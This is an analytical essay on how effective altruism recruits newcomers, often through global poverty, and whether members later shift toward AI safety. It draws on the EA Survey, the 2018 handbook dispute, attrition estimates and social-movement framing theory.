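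Some organisers disliked being part of this. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's group, told 34th Street that the Centre gave the group grant money and connected her with mentors whom she found "proselytize-y". She said she left the post because "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt". *Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation* proposes that people use the movement to work out their values and then connect with whichever field suits them, instead of heading for a job at an effective altruist organisation. The Centre has kept the funnel, and reports in *CEA is growing again* that each tier grew by 20–25% in 2025.

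### The fear of distortion

A year before it published the funnel, the Centre had decided to seek fewer, better-informed recruits rather than mass publicity. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, compared outreach to the children's game in which a message changes as players whisper it down a line. The fidelity of a method is how much of the original message survives. It depends on how many ideas a speaker can cover, how much nuance she can add, whether the setting makes it easy for people to change their minds, and whether she can adjust to their reactions. Political arguments on Twitter do badly on all four, and long conversations do well.

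Press coverage of "earning to give", the idea of taking a well-paid job to donate more, became a cautionary example for the Centre. MacAskill had written a 15-page philosophy paper on the idea, with careful points about who would otherwise take the job, but newspapers ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The Centre then moved away from the mass media and towards books, podcasts, conferences and academic work.

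The model can both help and hinder disclosure. A newcomer who spends a weekend at a conference will hear the argument about AI properly, with objections, but a speaker with only ten minutes has a respectable reason to leave AI out. The model's author later added that misunderstandings about effective giving do relatively little harm, so those ideas are safer to spread widely. An organisation that followed both pieces of advice would talk to newspapers about malaria nets and to conference-goers about AI. Critics complain of roughly this gap, which could arise without anyone wanting to mislead people.

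### What local groups told newcomers

Poverty was the obvious topic for a volunteer at a university fair to open with. One sample pitch for student organisers, drawing on a talk by Toby Ord, is that each student could save tens or hundreds of children without much change to their own standard of living. Students can understand this in a minute and look up the evidence that evening. The pitch can cause problems later if they find that the organisers spend most of their time on something else.

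*Harvard EA's 2018–19 Vision* passes on advice to treat outreach as an offer that people can take or leave. A useful test of an event was whether people left knowing if effective altruism interested them. Many of the Oxford group's speaker events failed this test, as did its fundraising campaign. The advice was also that organisers should first find an entry point that captures a person's interest, since she would pick up the basics soon enough.

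These two suggestions are in tension. A medical student who comes in through global health and hears about nothing else for a month doesn't yet know whether the movement as a whole interests her.

An organiser can mention AI at the first meeting so that nobody feels misled later. People who find the subject absurd can then leave before they have given the group much time or money. But some people will leave whom a fuller explanation would have persuaded, and the speaker has to introduce a strange idea in a few sentences, which is contrary to the fidelity model.

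*Moderation and Content*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's guidance on introductory material, asks for something similar and also covers the Centre's advice to local groups. It says staff aim to share the arguments for some of the main areas, mention that there are others, make clear that members disagree about the right split, and encourage people to make up their own minds. A group that followed this guidance would have to include AI, but could still wait until week six to introduce it.

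### The 2018 handbook

The biggest public dispute over introductory material was about whether it contained too much on AI. On 2 May 2018 the Centre released the second edition of its *Effective Altruism Handbook*. In *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition*, Dalton (2018) hoped that the handbook would become a reference point for newcomers and a summary that local groups could share with their members.

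One reader, commenting under *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook*, calculated that AI took up 45.7% of the pages about causes. In each of the articles on poverty and on animals, more than half the text gave reasons not to choose that cause. Only 16% of respondents to the movement's survey had put AI first, but the reader thought anyone who finished the handbook would assume there was a consensus that AI mattered most.

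Another commenter defended the handbook's balance by counting staff at organisations that posted updates in the movement's newsletter. About 66% worked at organisations focused on the far future, 22% at those focused on poverty and 12% at those focused on animals. A third commenter pointed out that this count left out effective altruists who fought poverty at Oxfam or in a government department, since Oxfam has no reason to send updates to the newsletter. The handbook reflected the work of the movement's own organisations fairly well but the views of ordinary members poorly, so the argument was about whose opinion an introduction should represent.

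Dalton apologised for not consulting more widely and promised to label the handbook as the Centre's own project. He said he had included several articles on AI because the subject was unusual, easy to misinterpret, and needed more background than global health did. In this case, the concern for fidelity led to more material on AI rather than less.

The Centre for Effective Altruism later judged itself more harshly in *Mistakes we've made*, where staff admit that the handbook "ostensibly represented EA thinking as a whole" but really represented the views of some of them. They also list the reading list on EffectiveAltruism.org's homepage, which from late 2017 until early 2021 covered several longtermist causes but not global poverty, then the most popular cause among members. As a further case, they cite an in-depth course that gave less attention to poverty and animals from early 2021 until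 2022. The staff use the word "dishonest" only for the marketing of a 2016 conference, when colleagues invented deadlines and sent emails in the names of people who hadn't checked the content.

The 2019 homepage of the movement's official website fits poorly with the bait-and-switch theory. It presented the controversial causes first, and visitors had to look elsewhere for the popular one. However, someone who arrived there from a newspaper article about malaria nets would have noticed an abrupt change of subject.

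Even measuring the balance proved difficult. *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* (2018) counted 11.5 hours of talks on existential risk at that year's EA Global, against 4.5 on animals and 3 on poverty. The conference's curator replied that AI and other catastrophic risks made up 25% of talks, animals 21% and global health 14%. Much of the difference came from talks on policy, rationality and the movement itself, which the curator counted separately. Existential risk comes first in both counts, with about 61% of the paper's hours and 42% of the curator's talks when only the three causes are included.

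The critic suggested that anything presented as representative of effective altruism should give at least 20% of its space to each of the three causes, but conceded that exact ratios would be hard to set and would go out of date. For a later version of the handbook, the Centre's staff instead took comments from about 15 people, including critics of previous editions, and added criticism to the further reading for each session, according to *Give us feedback on the new version*. Thousands of people probably use the handbook each year, according to *Request for public input*. Balance makes the handbook fairer to the causes, but it can mislead newcomers who take equal space to mean that the people in charge are equally interested in each one.

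### Principles instead of causes

Zach Robinson, who had recently become chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), tried to avoid the problem by defining effective altruism without tying it to a particular cause. In *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (Robinson, 2024), he wrote that effective altruism is a way of asking how best to help others, guided by principles such as impartiality, and that it is not AI safety, longtermism or effective giving.

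Robinson also disclosed how the Centre prioritised causes. At the EA Global conferences in 2023, a third of the main-stage content covered topics that applied to every cause. Existential risk took up 64% of the rest, global health 21% and animals 15%. He expected AI safety to keep receiving the most attention. He refused to match the content to members' survey answers, because members hadn't all thought equally hard about which causes matter, and because the Centre exists to improve the world rather than satisfy its members. The Centre had instead tended to defer to heavily engaged people and experts. Robinson worried that this was circular, since organisers could use a survey of leaders to justify focusing on existential risk, invite more people who worked on it, and then survey those people.

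Robinson's own history supports the approach. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning effective altruism, but he thought the concern was a delusion of privileged people in technology. He then joined Open Philanthropy for other reasons, and took AI seriously only after many hours of conversation with people who shared his values, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor. He also followed the path that critics describe, though nobody seems to have hidden from him where it led.

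A definition based on principles gives newcomers little idea of which causes they are likely to end up supporting. A commenter on Robinson's post suggested that the Centre should tell new members early on about the practical reasons for its emphasis, including the influence of funders. The commenter also thought that judging local organisers by the causes their recruits chose meant no longer putting principles first.

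MacAskill suspects the opposite. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), he supports the principles but worries that people use them as "cover" for promoting the same old causes. He thinks AI has changed the world enough to require new ones, such as the welfare of AI systems and the risk of AI-enabled coups. He complains that after the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, the movement adopted a "PR mentality", asking what was good for the brand instead of which ideas were true and important. He argues that effective altruists will be controversial whatever they do, so extra candour now does them less harm.

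The Centre has not changed direction. In *Stewardship*, Robinson and Howie (2025) set out a strategy for 2025 and 2026 that rules out "becoming an AI org" and aims to grow the movement, find more funders and repair the brand. They want honest messages that appeal to both members and outsiders, and hope that effective altruists will be able to work elsewhere without hiding their ideas or associations. It is not yet clear whether a brand campaign can achieve this without the habits MacAskill dislikes.

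### Recruiting for AI under its own name

Some people, including Nanda and Alexander in 2022, had already argued that it would be simpler to tell recruits about the danger and leave out the philosophy. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's work on growing the longtermist community, took this further in a memo she wrote in July 2022 and published in 2023. She wanted people who prioritised existential risk to emphasise the risk itself more when they recruited, and effective altruism and longtermism less.

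Zabel argued mainly on practical grounds that many capable people dislike moral philosophy but would happily help to prevent a catastrophe. She asked her colleagues to imagine waking up with no memory of the movement's history and hearing that AI might soon threaten everyone. They would hardly start by teaching people a general theory of altruism. She also had a moral worry, writing that it felt "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism first while expecting them to move on to something more specific. Those who discovered the real emphasis later tended to be surprised and disappointed.

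She didn't want to stop recruiting through effective altruism, which had supplied a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk. She knew of relatively few who had come through the direct argument alone. She proposed shifting a moderate amount of effort to the direct argument for a few years to see what happened.

One reply was that principles outlast any single cause. If recruits join only because they think the risk is high, they may leave once it seems lower. The writer suggested that if the movement had dropped its principles in the early 2010s and simply told people that effective charities are effective, its members might have taken much longer to notice existential risk. The writer was about 50% confident of being right.

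MacAskill made a related point about promoting a means rather than a goal. People who hear that they should eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to supply the same amount of meat. Similarly, someone who learns only that AI will be enormously powerful may decide that the benefits are worth the danger and try to speed up its development.

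Others had the opposite worry to Zabel's about honesty. Many effective altruists had reached existential risk by following their principles, so concealing the link between the two could mislead people. A separate AI safety group is open about its cause, but a student who joins one may not know that it shares funders and ideas with effective altruism, which might matter to them. The Atlas Fellowship, a summer programme for teenagers in 2022, had neither AI nor effective altruism in its name. 34th Street reports that one of its aims was to introduce students to effective altruism and related ideas, and that Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund paid for it. One student heard AI researchers speak there and left convinced that the problem was serious.

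### Organisations and student groups since 2025

80,000 Hours made the clearest change when it shifted its focus towards AGI. Bowerman (2025) wrote in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that one reason was that companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030. Many staff already considered AI the most important priority. The job board would still list other roles but set a higher bar for them, and the organisation might promote its older articles on other causes less prominently. It also acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected, and suggested that someone else might start a careers service for them.

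The announcement brought 80,000 Hours' public work closer to a ranking it had published nine years earlier. Jess Binksmith, replying to readers' concerns on its behalf, hoped an explicit focus would make its views on the most pressing problems clearer. *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, by a self-described young newcomer, calls the change potentially justified but objects to the lack of transparency and input. The complaint about input seems fairer than the one about transparency, because 80,000 Hours published its reasons and the drawbacks it expected.

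People can still discover 80,000 Hours through its older, general careers guide. The organisation decided to go ahead with a book version, partly because it had a publisher and the text was nearly ready. It also expected the book to help its narrower aims by reaching more people and encouraging them to think about impact. Someone who buys the book for general advice will therefore find an organisation that mostly wants to help people work on AI. Caveats, which Binksmith suggested for the existing guide, can deal with this if readers see them.

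Open Philanthropy disclosed much less when it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, since neither name identifies a cause. Outsiders can learn more about its priorities from its grants. In July 2026 it greatly increased its support for GiveWell with a gift of $1 billion, though it said this could be a one-off.

The older introduction, through global health, is still in use on campus. At the first meeting of the University of Pennsylvania's revived effective altruism group, its president, Hazem Hassan, told students that training one guide dog cost around $40,000 in 2013, while surgery to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, cost less than $20. The price of one dog could therefore pay for about 2,000 operations. Hassan had planned to become an entrepreneur and give money away, but was considering a career in AI safety. He also told 34th Street that he could multiply his impact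 by convincing others to do the same. MacAskill observes that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups at universities, so more students now encounter AI first and may never hear the global health comparison.

### One talk under three rules

An invented example shows how little it takes to change what a newcomer knows. A student group has six organisers, four of whom plan to work on AI safety. Its introductory talk lasts ten minutes and opens with the guide dog example. Four weekly meetings follow, the last of which is about AI.

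The loosest rule requires the speaker to say only true things and answer questions honestly. If nobody asks about AI, she can talk about guide dogs and malaria nets and never mention it. A stricter rule requires her to mention AI in the talk, so she adds, "We also think advanced AI could be very dangerous, and we'll discuss that in week four." The strictest rule requires her to disclose the organisers' priorities and what they hope newcomers will do. She says, "Four of the six of us plan to work on AI safety. We'd like some of you to consider it, but you're welcome if you only care about poverty."

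| Rule for the speaker | What a newcomer knows after ten minutes | What she knows after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Say only true things | Some charities achieve far more than others. She assumes the group is about poverty. | The case for working on AI, and perhaps from conversation that most organisers favour it. She may wonder why nobody said so. |
| Mention AI | The group covers AI as well, but she can't tell how important it is to the organisers. | The case for working on AI. She may still think that the organisers divide their efforts evenly. |
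| Disclose priorities and hopes | Most organisers put AI first and would like recruits. She doesn't yet know why. | The case for working on AI, which she has been able to weigh knowing what the organisers wanted. |

The strictest version takes about ten seconds longer than the loosest. It may also lead some people to leave, because the speaker states an odd conclusion without time to defend it. By the end of the month, all three newcomers have heard the same arguments about AI, but they have also made friends in the group, so leaving in week four is harder than leaving after ten minutes.

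## What member surveys show about changes of cause

Forum posts show that some members joined effective altruism out of concern about poverty and later put AI first. The main evidence on how many did so is the EA Survey, a questionnaire that began in 2014 and had its eighth round in 2024.

### Who takes the survey

Rethink Charity ran the early rounds of the EA Survey with volunteers, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs it. Anyone can take part. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited everyone engaged with the community, "however loosely". That year 2,078 people responded, about 40% fewer than in 2022.

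The survey's sample is opt-in, meaning that respondents choose to take part. There is no membership list to sample at random, so nobody knows how closely the respondents resemble the movement as a whole. The survey team suspects that less engaged people are less likely to answer. The results also depend on how people hear about the survey. In 2024, 29% of respondents came through a direct email, 19% through 80,000 Hours and 15% through Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's current blog. About 16% of all respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours, but this fell to 11.5% when the team excluded those whom 80,000 Hours had sent to the survey.

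Each round also reaches a different set of people. Between 2018 and 2019, for example, climate change overtook AI as the cause with the second-largest number of "top priority" ratings. Rethink Charity couldn't say why. Long-standing members might have changed their minds, the movement might have recruited more people who cared about the climate, or the survey might have reached more of them.

### The trend since 2015

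In 2015, respondents to a survey of effective altruism community members rated global poverty well above every other cause. By 2024, respondents rated risks from AI about as highly. That year, 35% rated AI risks a top priority and 30% rated global health and poverty a top priority, while about 70% put each at or near the top. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a February 2026 summary of the results, Ballan reports that AI and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the survey first included them.

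Members still support helping the poor, even though AI has risen among their priorities. Respondents rate each cause separately, on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority, and can give several causes the highest rating. In 2022, 26% gave their highest rating to both a longtermist cause and one that helps people in the near term. In the 2024 survey, respondents said on average that the movement should devote 36.6% of its resources to people in the near term, 35.0% to longtermist causes and 24.3% to animals.

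Highly engaged members would give 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to helping people in the near term, compared with 29.7% and 45.8% among less engaged members. The gap was wider in 2022, when the team looked at which causes each person rated highest. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes and 13% only to near-term ones, compared with 26% and 31% among less engaged respondents.

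This pattern fits a critic's view that the movement changes people as it draws them in, but it would also appear if people who already cared about AI found more to do once they joined, since so many of the movement's jobs and events are about AI. The engagement scale makes the second explanation more likely, because its higher levels give going to an EA Global conference, applying for career coaching or working at an aligned organisation as examples. A nurse who gives a fifth of her salary to malaria charities but never goes to a conference might well call herself moderately engaged.

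Longtermist philosophy also seems to explain little of the latest rise in AI's ratings. Between 2022 and 2024, AI's ratings rose, while agreement that the very long-term future is the most important consideration fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People who rated AI highly still tended to favour longtermist causes in general. But ChatGPT had its first two years of public use in this period, and some members probably became more worried about AI for the same reasons as everyone else.

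The 2024 survey appears to be the latest with published results on causes. The team had planned a smaller interim survey for 2025 and a full one for 2026, but a reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been no survey in 2025.

### How many people moved from poverty to the long-term future?

In the comments on *Please Take the 2018 Effective Altruism Survey* (2018), a reader supported asking people which cause they had preferred when they first got involved. The answers would show what proportion of longtermists had joined through global health. The following year's survey asked a similar question.

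Of the 1,944 people who answered in 2019, 42% said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had started with. Rethink Charity sorted 784 written descriptions of the earlier cause. Global poverty was the most common, at 57%, followed by climate change at 11%. On another question, where respondents had to choose one of five broad areas, about 54% of those who had changed cause chose the long-term future.

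The figures of 57% and 54% don't show how many of the people who changed had moved from poverty to the long-term future. Multiplying them gives 31%, but this would be correct only if people who started with poverty were exactly as likely to end up favoring the long-term future as people who started with something else.

Of every 100 respondents who changed cause, 57 started with poverty and 54 now choose the long-term future. At least 11 of those 54 must have started with poverty, because only 43 people started with another cause, and all 54 may have. Since 42% of the sample changed cause, between about 5% and 23% of all respondents moved from poverty to the long-term future.

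| Assumption | Poverty to long-term future, per 100 who changed | Other causes to long-term future, per 100 who changed | Share of all respondents who moved from poverty to long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who started elsewhere now chooses the long-term future | 11 | 43 | about 5% |
| The starting cause makes no difference | 31 | 23 | about 13% |
| Nobody who started elsewhere now chooses the long-term future | 54 | 0 | about 23% |

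Neither extreme is likely. Rethink Charity reported that the long-term future was the most common choice among people who had started with causes other than poverty, which rules out the bottom row. It was also the most common choice among those who had started with poverty, but this is only weak evidence against the top row. With five options, the most popular one may attract only slightly more than a fifth of people, and a fifth of 57 is about 11. The calculation also treats both percentages as shares of everyone who changed, although some of those people didn't describe their earlier cause.

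Fewer than a quarter of respondents in 2019, and perhaps far fewer, fit the familiar story of someone who joins because of global health and later moves to AI. That is still a lot of people, and they may have had disproportionate influence, since highly engaged respondents were more likely to have changed cause.

In the same survey, 55% of the people who chose the long-term future had changed cause since joining. People who chose the long-term future made up 41% of the sample, so the 45% of them who had put it first from the beginning were roughly 18% of all respondents. Switching was less common among people who chose global poverty, 84% of whom had never changed cause. The survey team has since said that about 60% of longtermists used to prioritise something else, and that this share has been stable over time.

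Some of these changes are smaller than they sound. A person who switched from nuclear war to AI could count as having changed cause, though both are existential risks. Someone who moved from malaria to climate change might count as having switched to the long-term future, because 46% of those who rated climate change a top priority chose the long-term future when they could pick only one broad area. Respondents were also relying on memory, so a member who now works on AI may remember doubting poverty charities earlier than she did.

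People who had changed cause had been involved for 3.6 years on average, compared with 3.2 years for those who hadn't. One would expect a bigger difference if the movement slowly turned poverty donors into longtermists. Perhaps most people who change cause do so in their first year or two, or perhaps many of the long-standing members who didn't change had left before the survey.

A supplementary survey of about 600 people, carried out around the beginning of 2024, bears more directly on the charge of bait and switch. About 57% thought they probably would have got involved even if the movement hadn't been working on the causes they cared about most at the time, and 32% thought they probably wouldn't have. Most also said that the movement's principles had mattered more to them than its particular causes. This supports the defenders' claim that poverty was, for many people, an example of a more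 general idea. But about a third seem to have come for a cause, and those who did and then lost interest in the movement were less likely to take the survey.

### The same people, two years apart

Memory is less of a problem when researchers survey the same people twice. Hurford and Barnett (2017) used encrypted email addresses to find 184 people who had taken the survey in both 2015 and 2017. They counted how many had moved each cause into the top two ratings and how many had moved it out.

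Thirty-six people added AI to their list of important causes and seven removed it, a net gain of 29. Other work on the far future gained 14. Nine people added poverty and 17 removed it, a net loss of only eight, so most of the members who added AI seem to have done so without removing poverty. But if only the highest rating counts, poverty lost a net 24 people and AI gained a net 11, less than half as many.

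This is the best direct evidence that members change their minds in favour of AI. Chance or a change in who was answering can't easily explain 36 moves in one direction and seven in the other. However, the 184 were unusual because they were still interested enough after two years to fill in the questionnaire again, and they gave the same email address both times. Hurford reports in *EA Survey 2018 Series* that only 16% of the people who identified as effective altruists and gave an address in 2015 appeared again with the same address in 2017. The comparison can't show whether or how the other 84% changed their views.

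Hurford and Barnett also compared veterans, who had learned about effective altruism by 2013, with people who had found it later. In the 2017 survey, the veterans were much less likely than the newcomers to put poverty at or near the top, though most still did. About half the veterans put AI there, and the newcomers were less keen on it. This looks like conversion, with people moving from poverty toward AI the longer they are involved.

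But in the 2015 survey, newcomers were slightly less favourable to poverty as a cause than veterans were. If new members had always started out keen on poverty and then cooled, the newcomers should have favoured it more. Hurford and Barnett accepted that the separation between the two intakes "may be down to initial dispositions, rather than later conversions". They still thought their results as a whole suggested that more exposure to the movement makes people more likely to support AI safety.

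### How departures can look like persuasion

Suppose 80 people join a local group in the same autumn, 60 of whom put poverty first and 20 existential risk. Over the next five years nobody changes their mind, but the group talks more and more about AI. Three-quarters of the poverty members leave because they find little to do there, while only a quarter of the existential risk members leave, so 15 of each remain.

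In a hypothetical group, a first-year survey finds that 75% of members put poverty first and 25% put existential risk first. Over the next five years most of the poverty members leave, and a second survey finds that each cause has 50%. An outsider comparing the two surveys might conclude that the group had persuaded many of its poverty members to switch to existential risk.

In this case, all 30 remaining members would answer the 2019 question by saying they had never changed cause. In the real survey, 42% of respondents said they had, so departures can't be the whole explanation. But departures can still make persuasion look more effective than it is. Suppose that 12 of the 60 poverty members switch to existential risk soon after joining, and that people then leave at the same rates as before, according to the cause they now favour. Of the 48 who still put poverty first, 12 remain, as do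 nine of the 12 converts. A survey of the remaining members would find that nine of the 21 who had joined for poverty, or 43%, had changed their minds, when the true figure was 12 out of 60, or 20%.

Rethink Priorities' *Engagement* explains the same difficulty with an invented trait, being "jazzy". If the most engaged respondents tend to be jazzy, this may be because jazzy people are more likely to become engaged, or because they fill in the survey only while they are heavily involved, whereas others fill it in regardless. Either explanation could also account for the engagement gap, with "longtermist" in place of "jazzy".

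### Who leaves

How much this matters depends on how many people leave and whether their top causes differ from those of the people who stay. There are several estimates of how many leave, but they measure different things.

Hurford gives three estimates of how many members stay. Matching email addresses suggests that about 16% remain after four or five years, but this method counts anyone who changes their address as having left. Giving What We Can estimated in 2014 that 5.8% of its members stopped giving each year. At that rate, about 74% would remain after five years, but the rate comes from a single year's data. For the third estimate, Hurford compared the roughly 1,500 people who took the 2014 survey with the 885 respondents in 2018 who said they had joined in 2014 or earlier, which implies that about 60% stayed. Hurford trusted this figure most, although someone who joined in 2013 and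 skipped the 2014 survey could answer the 2018 one and offset someone who had left.

The rate is much lower among the most involved. In *More empirical data on 'value drift'* (Todd, 2020), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours followed up on 69 people who had attended a weekend retreat in 2014. He counted them as dropouts if they no longer did anything as demanding as keeping a giving pledge. Six years later about ten had dropped out, but only one of the 24 speakers had. From this and other samples, he estimated that about 10% of the most engaged and socially integrated members leave over five years, compared with about 40% of people who have taken the giving pledge but are otherwise not very involved.

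CEA (2021) checked how many people who had used its services in 2020 did so again in 2021. Automatic record matching found 50–70% of them, depending on the group. A staff member also searched by hand for the unmatched people among the 129 who had said they worked at effective altruist organisations, and only about six seemed to have really left.

If a movement had 100 highly engaged members who all put existential risk first and 100 lightly involved pledgers who all put poverty first, Todd's estimates suggest that 90 of the first group and 60 of the second would remain after five years. The share of members who put existential risk first would rise from 50% to 60%. The real effect would be smaller, because cause and engagement are much less closely linked. Departures would be enough to exaggerate a trend but probably not to create one as large as the change since 2015.

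This assumes that people leave because they are less involved, whatever their cause. Some do leave over causes. In 2019, 18% of respondents said their interest in effective altruism had fallen over the past year. Of those who explained the fall, 18% said they were too busy, the most common reason, and 12% cited a mismatch between their preferred causes and the movement's, the second most common. Some of this second group were frustrated that one cause area had come to dominate. For *Retention in EA*, West (2021) asked roughly 20 people who knew the subject well, mostly organisers of groups outside universities, why members leave. Their main answers were that people couldn't find a way to contribute, didn't fit in, fell out with someone, burned out, or had a major life change such as a new baby. Disagreement about causes was not among the main reasons, though someone who wants to work on malaria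 in a group that talks about AI might well say that she couldn't contribute or didn't fit in.

West also spent a day looking for comparable figures from other movements. The best available were for youth groups at Southern Baptist megachurches, vegetarians, and the volunteers who registered Black voters in Mississippi during the Freedom Summer of 1964. West tentatively concluded that effective altruism keeps its members slightly better than any of these, so losing a large share of recruits within a few years is not in itself a sign that they felt cheated.

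The 2024 survey contains mixed evidence on whether members who prioritize global poverty are still more likely to leave. People who gave AI a higher priority tended to be more satisfied with the community, while those who gave global poverty the highest priority were less satisfied than those who rated it in the middle. But respondents' ratings of AI and global poverty made almost no difference to how likely they thought they were to be involved in three years. It seems that people who care most about poverty are a little less happy in the movement but don't expect to leave it. Most of those unhappy enough to leave had stopped answering surveys by then.

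People also often leave only partially. After the collapse of FTX, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* reported that 5.5% of respondents had stopped attending effective altruist events and 4.3% had stopped working on any of the movement's projects, but only 2.5% had stopped donating. Someone who avoids the conferences but keeps giving to malaria charities may have left the community and still support the cause, and a survey that reaches people through the community will probably miss them.

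### How people arrive

A movement's membership can also change because new recruits differ from earlier ones. In 2014, 39% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of AI for years. Many of them may well have been worried about AI before they heard the case for bed nets. By 2024, LessWrong's share had fallen below 10%. Personal contacts were now the largest source at 18%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 16% and books, articles and blog posts at 13%.

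AI became more popular as the share of people arriving from LessWrong fell, which makes the simplest version of the selection theory less plausible. But 80,000 Hours, which has ranked AI first since 2016, became a larger source of recruits over the same period. Only 3–5% of respondents in 2014 and 2015 had first heard of the movement there, compared with about a quarter of the most recent recruits in 2024. It is even more important in helping people to get involved, with 59% of respondents in 2024 naming it as a factor, compared with 45% for personal contacts and 34% for GiveWell.

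In 2019 Rethink Charity tested how well these routes predicted a person's cause. Members of LessWrong were about 20 percentage points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future, after the analysis allowed for other differences. People who came in through Giving What We Can were 10 points more likely than others to choose poverty. But all the factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in people's choices. A student who finds 80,000 Hours by searching for "ethical career" may be hoping to work in global health, but her survey answer about where she first heard of the movement wouldn't show that.

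The survey team also sorted 1,196 people's accounts of how they first heard of effective altruism. In 31% of cases, an organisation or prominent member had reached out, for example through an advertisement or a talk. Another 24% had come across something effective altruists had made, such as a book or website, without anyone promoting it. The remaining 45% had heard from a friend, read about the movement in the news or found it in some other way. No organisation chose what this last group heard first, although a friend who had joined to help fight malaria might have started with that cause.

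Personal contacts also seem to matter more to highly engaged members. In 2024, 61% of highly engaged respondents said that contact with other members had been important in getting them involved, compared with 27% of less engaged ones. The difference was reversed for GiveWell, which 31% of highly engaged and 38% of less engaged respondents called important. People who come for advice about charities may be more likely to take the advice without becoming more involved. If so, part of the engagement gap existed from the start and did not result from people changing their minds or leaving.

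### What it would take to separate the explanations

The number of members who put AI first can change in only four ways, if the definition of a member stays the same:

The number of members who put AI first rises when existing members switch to AI or when newcomers join who already put it first. It falls when AI-first members switch to another cause or leave the movement.

Two ordinary surveys can estimate only the left-hand side, and only if they reach the same kinds of people each time. To calculate the share of members who prioritize AI, researchers would also need the same four numbers for everyone else, because that share rises whenever a member who prioritizes poverty leaves.

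A panel study, which follows the same people over time, could supply the missing numbers. It would have to begin before a newcomer's first meeting or very soon after, because someone who joins the study in her second year has already experienced much of what the researchers want to observe. The researchers would ask newcomers which cause they put first, which others they take seriously, and whether they have come across arguments about AI and extinction. They would repeat these questions every year in the same words, because wording can have large effects. In 2020, 68.5% of respondents agreed with a statement of longtermism. In 2022, 46% agreed with a differently worded one, which called the very long-term future the most important consideration in doing good.

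The hardest part would be keeping track of people who leave. In Todd's ideal study, researchers would choose the sample in advance, record whatever might predict dropping out, and follow up with everyone after five years. They would have to ask those who had left why they left and which cause they now put first. A survey of members can't reach someone who leaves after one meeting because the talk about AI put her off.

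The study would also have to be fairly large. CEA calculated that it would need 185 people to detect even a doubling in the share who leave each year, from 5% to 10%. Comparing members focused on poverty with those focused on AI, and recruits from GiveWell with recruits from LessWrong, would require several times that number.

The survey team has tracked individual respondents to explain a change in the movement's politics. The share of respondents who called themselves left-wing fell between 2022 and 2024, and a reader suspected that many of them had left because of the movement's scandals. The team looked for the 2022 respondents in the 2024 data. About 77% of those on the left were missing, but so were 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre. Of the 228 people on the left whom the team found again, 68% were still on the left and 27% had moved to the centre-left. Most of the decline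 therefore seems to have come from people changing their minds rather than leaving.

The same comparison is possible for causes, because more than 90% of respondents in both years either logged in or gave an email address. It would cover several times as many people as the 184 Hurford and Barnett followed. But around three-quarters of the 2022 respondents didn't reappear, and the team can't distinguish those who left effective altruism from those who skipped a questionnaire.

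Even a perfect panel survey couldn't show whether beginning with poverty makes people more likely to end up working on AI. Researchers would need to compare groups that mention AI in the first week with groups that wait until the sixth, preferably assigning the groups at random. They would have to count everyone who came to the first meeting, including those who never returned. If the same share of newcomers put AI first a year later in both sets of groups, waiting made no difference.

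## How people join other movements whose full aims are unpopular

Sociologists have studied for decades how people join other movements, including some that most of the public disliked. Their work suggests that it is common to enter a movement for one reason and stay for another. The movements below are very different morally, even if they recruit people in similar ways, as a peace campaign and a religious sect can.

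### Four ways to bring a message closer to its audience

*Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues, 1986) identifies four processes by which a movement's view of an issue comes to fit with what potential supporters already believe. It draws on fieldwork in two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) defines each process and collects later examples.

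Frame bridging connects a movement with people who already share its outlook but have no link to it. West German activists did this by tying their campaign against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to the concerns of peace, ecology, women's and labour groups.

Frame amplification strengthens or clarifies a value that the audience already holds. The slogan "Homeless, Not Helpless" is a harmless example. Amplification can also help to disguise an aim, as when American white separatists talked about "love", "pride" and "heritage preservation" to escape the stigma of white supremacy.

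In frame extension, a movement takes up issues outside its main concerns because potential supporters care about them. For example, a peace group might start to campaign against racism to attract people who consider racism more urgent. Frame extension often leads to quarrels over ideological purity. Ordinary members can also extend a movement's frame in ways its leaders dislike, as they did in the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886.

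Frame transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. A Black feminist collective attempted this by using FBI statistics and social science to challenge myths about rape and persuade people to take it more seriously.

Shifting a newcomer's concern from malaria to AI can involve two of these processes. A talk about bed nets amplifies the common belief that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases. The later argument that people who don't exist yet matter just as much is an attempt at transformation. Neither step requires lying. Benford and Snow think most movements try to amplify their audience's existing values, so a critic who shows only that effective altruists adapted their message to newcomers hasn't shown anything unusual.

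It is less clear how much framing achieves. Benford (1997) complained that the field still needed systematic empirical studies, more than two decades after sociologists had taken up the idea. Benford and Snow (2000) noted that researchers often credited a movement's victory to its having the most resonant frame, which is circular if winning is the only evidence of resonance. They knew of one systematic study of framing's effects, a comparison of 15 homeless people's organisations in eight American cities. A clear account of the problem or its solution appeared in more of the combinations of factors that led to success than any other factor did. But the study defined success as getting results for homeless people and didn't measure whether recruits changed their minds.

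### Joining before believing

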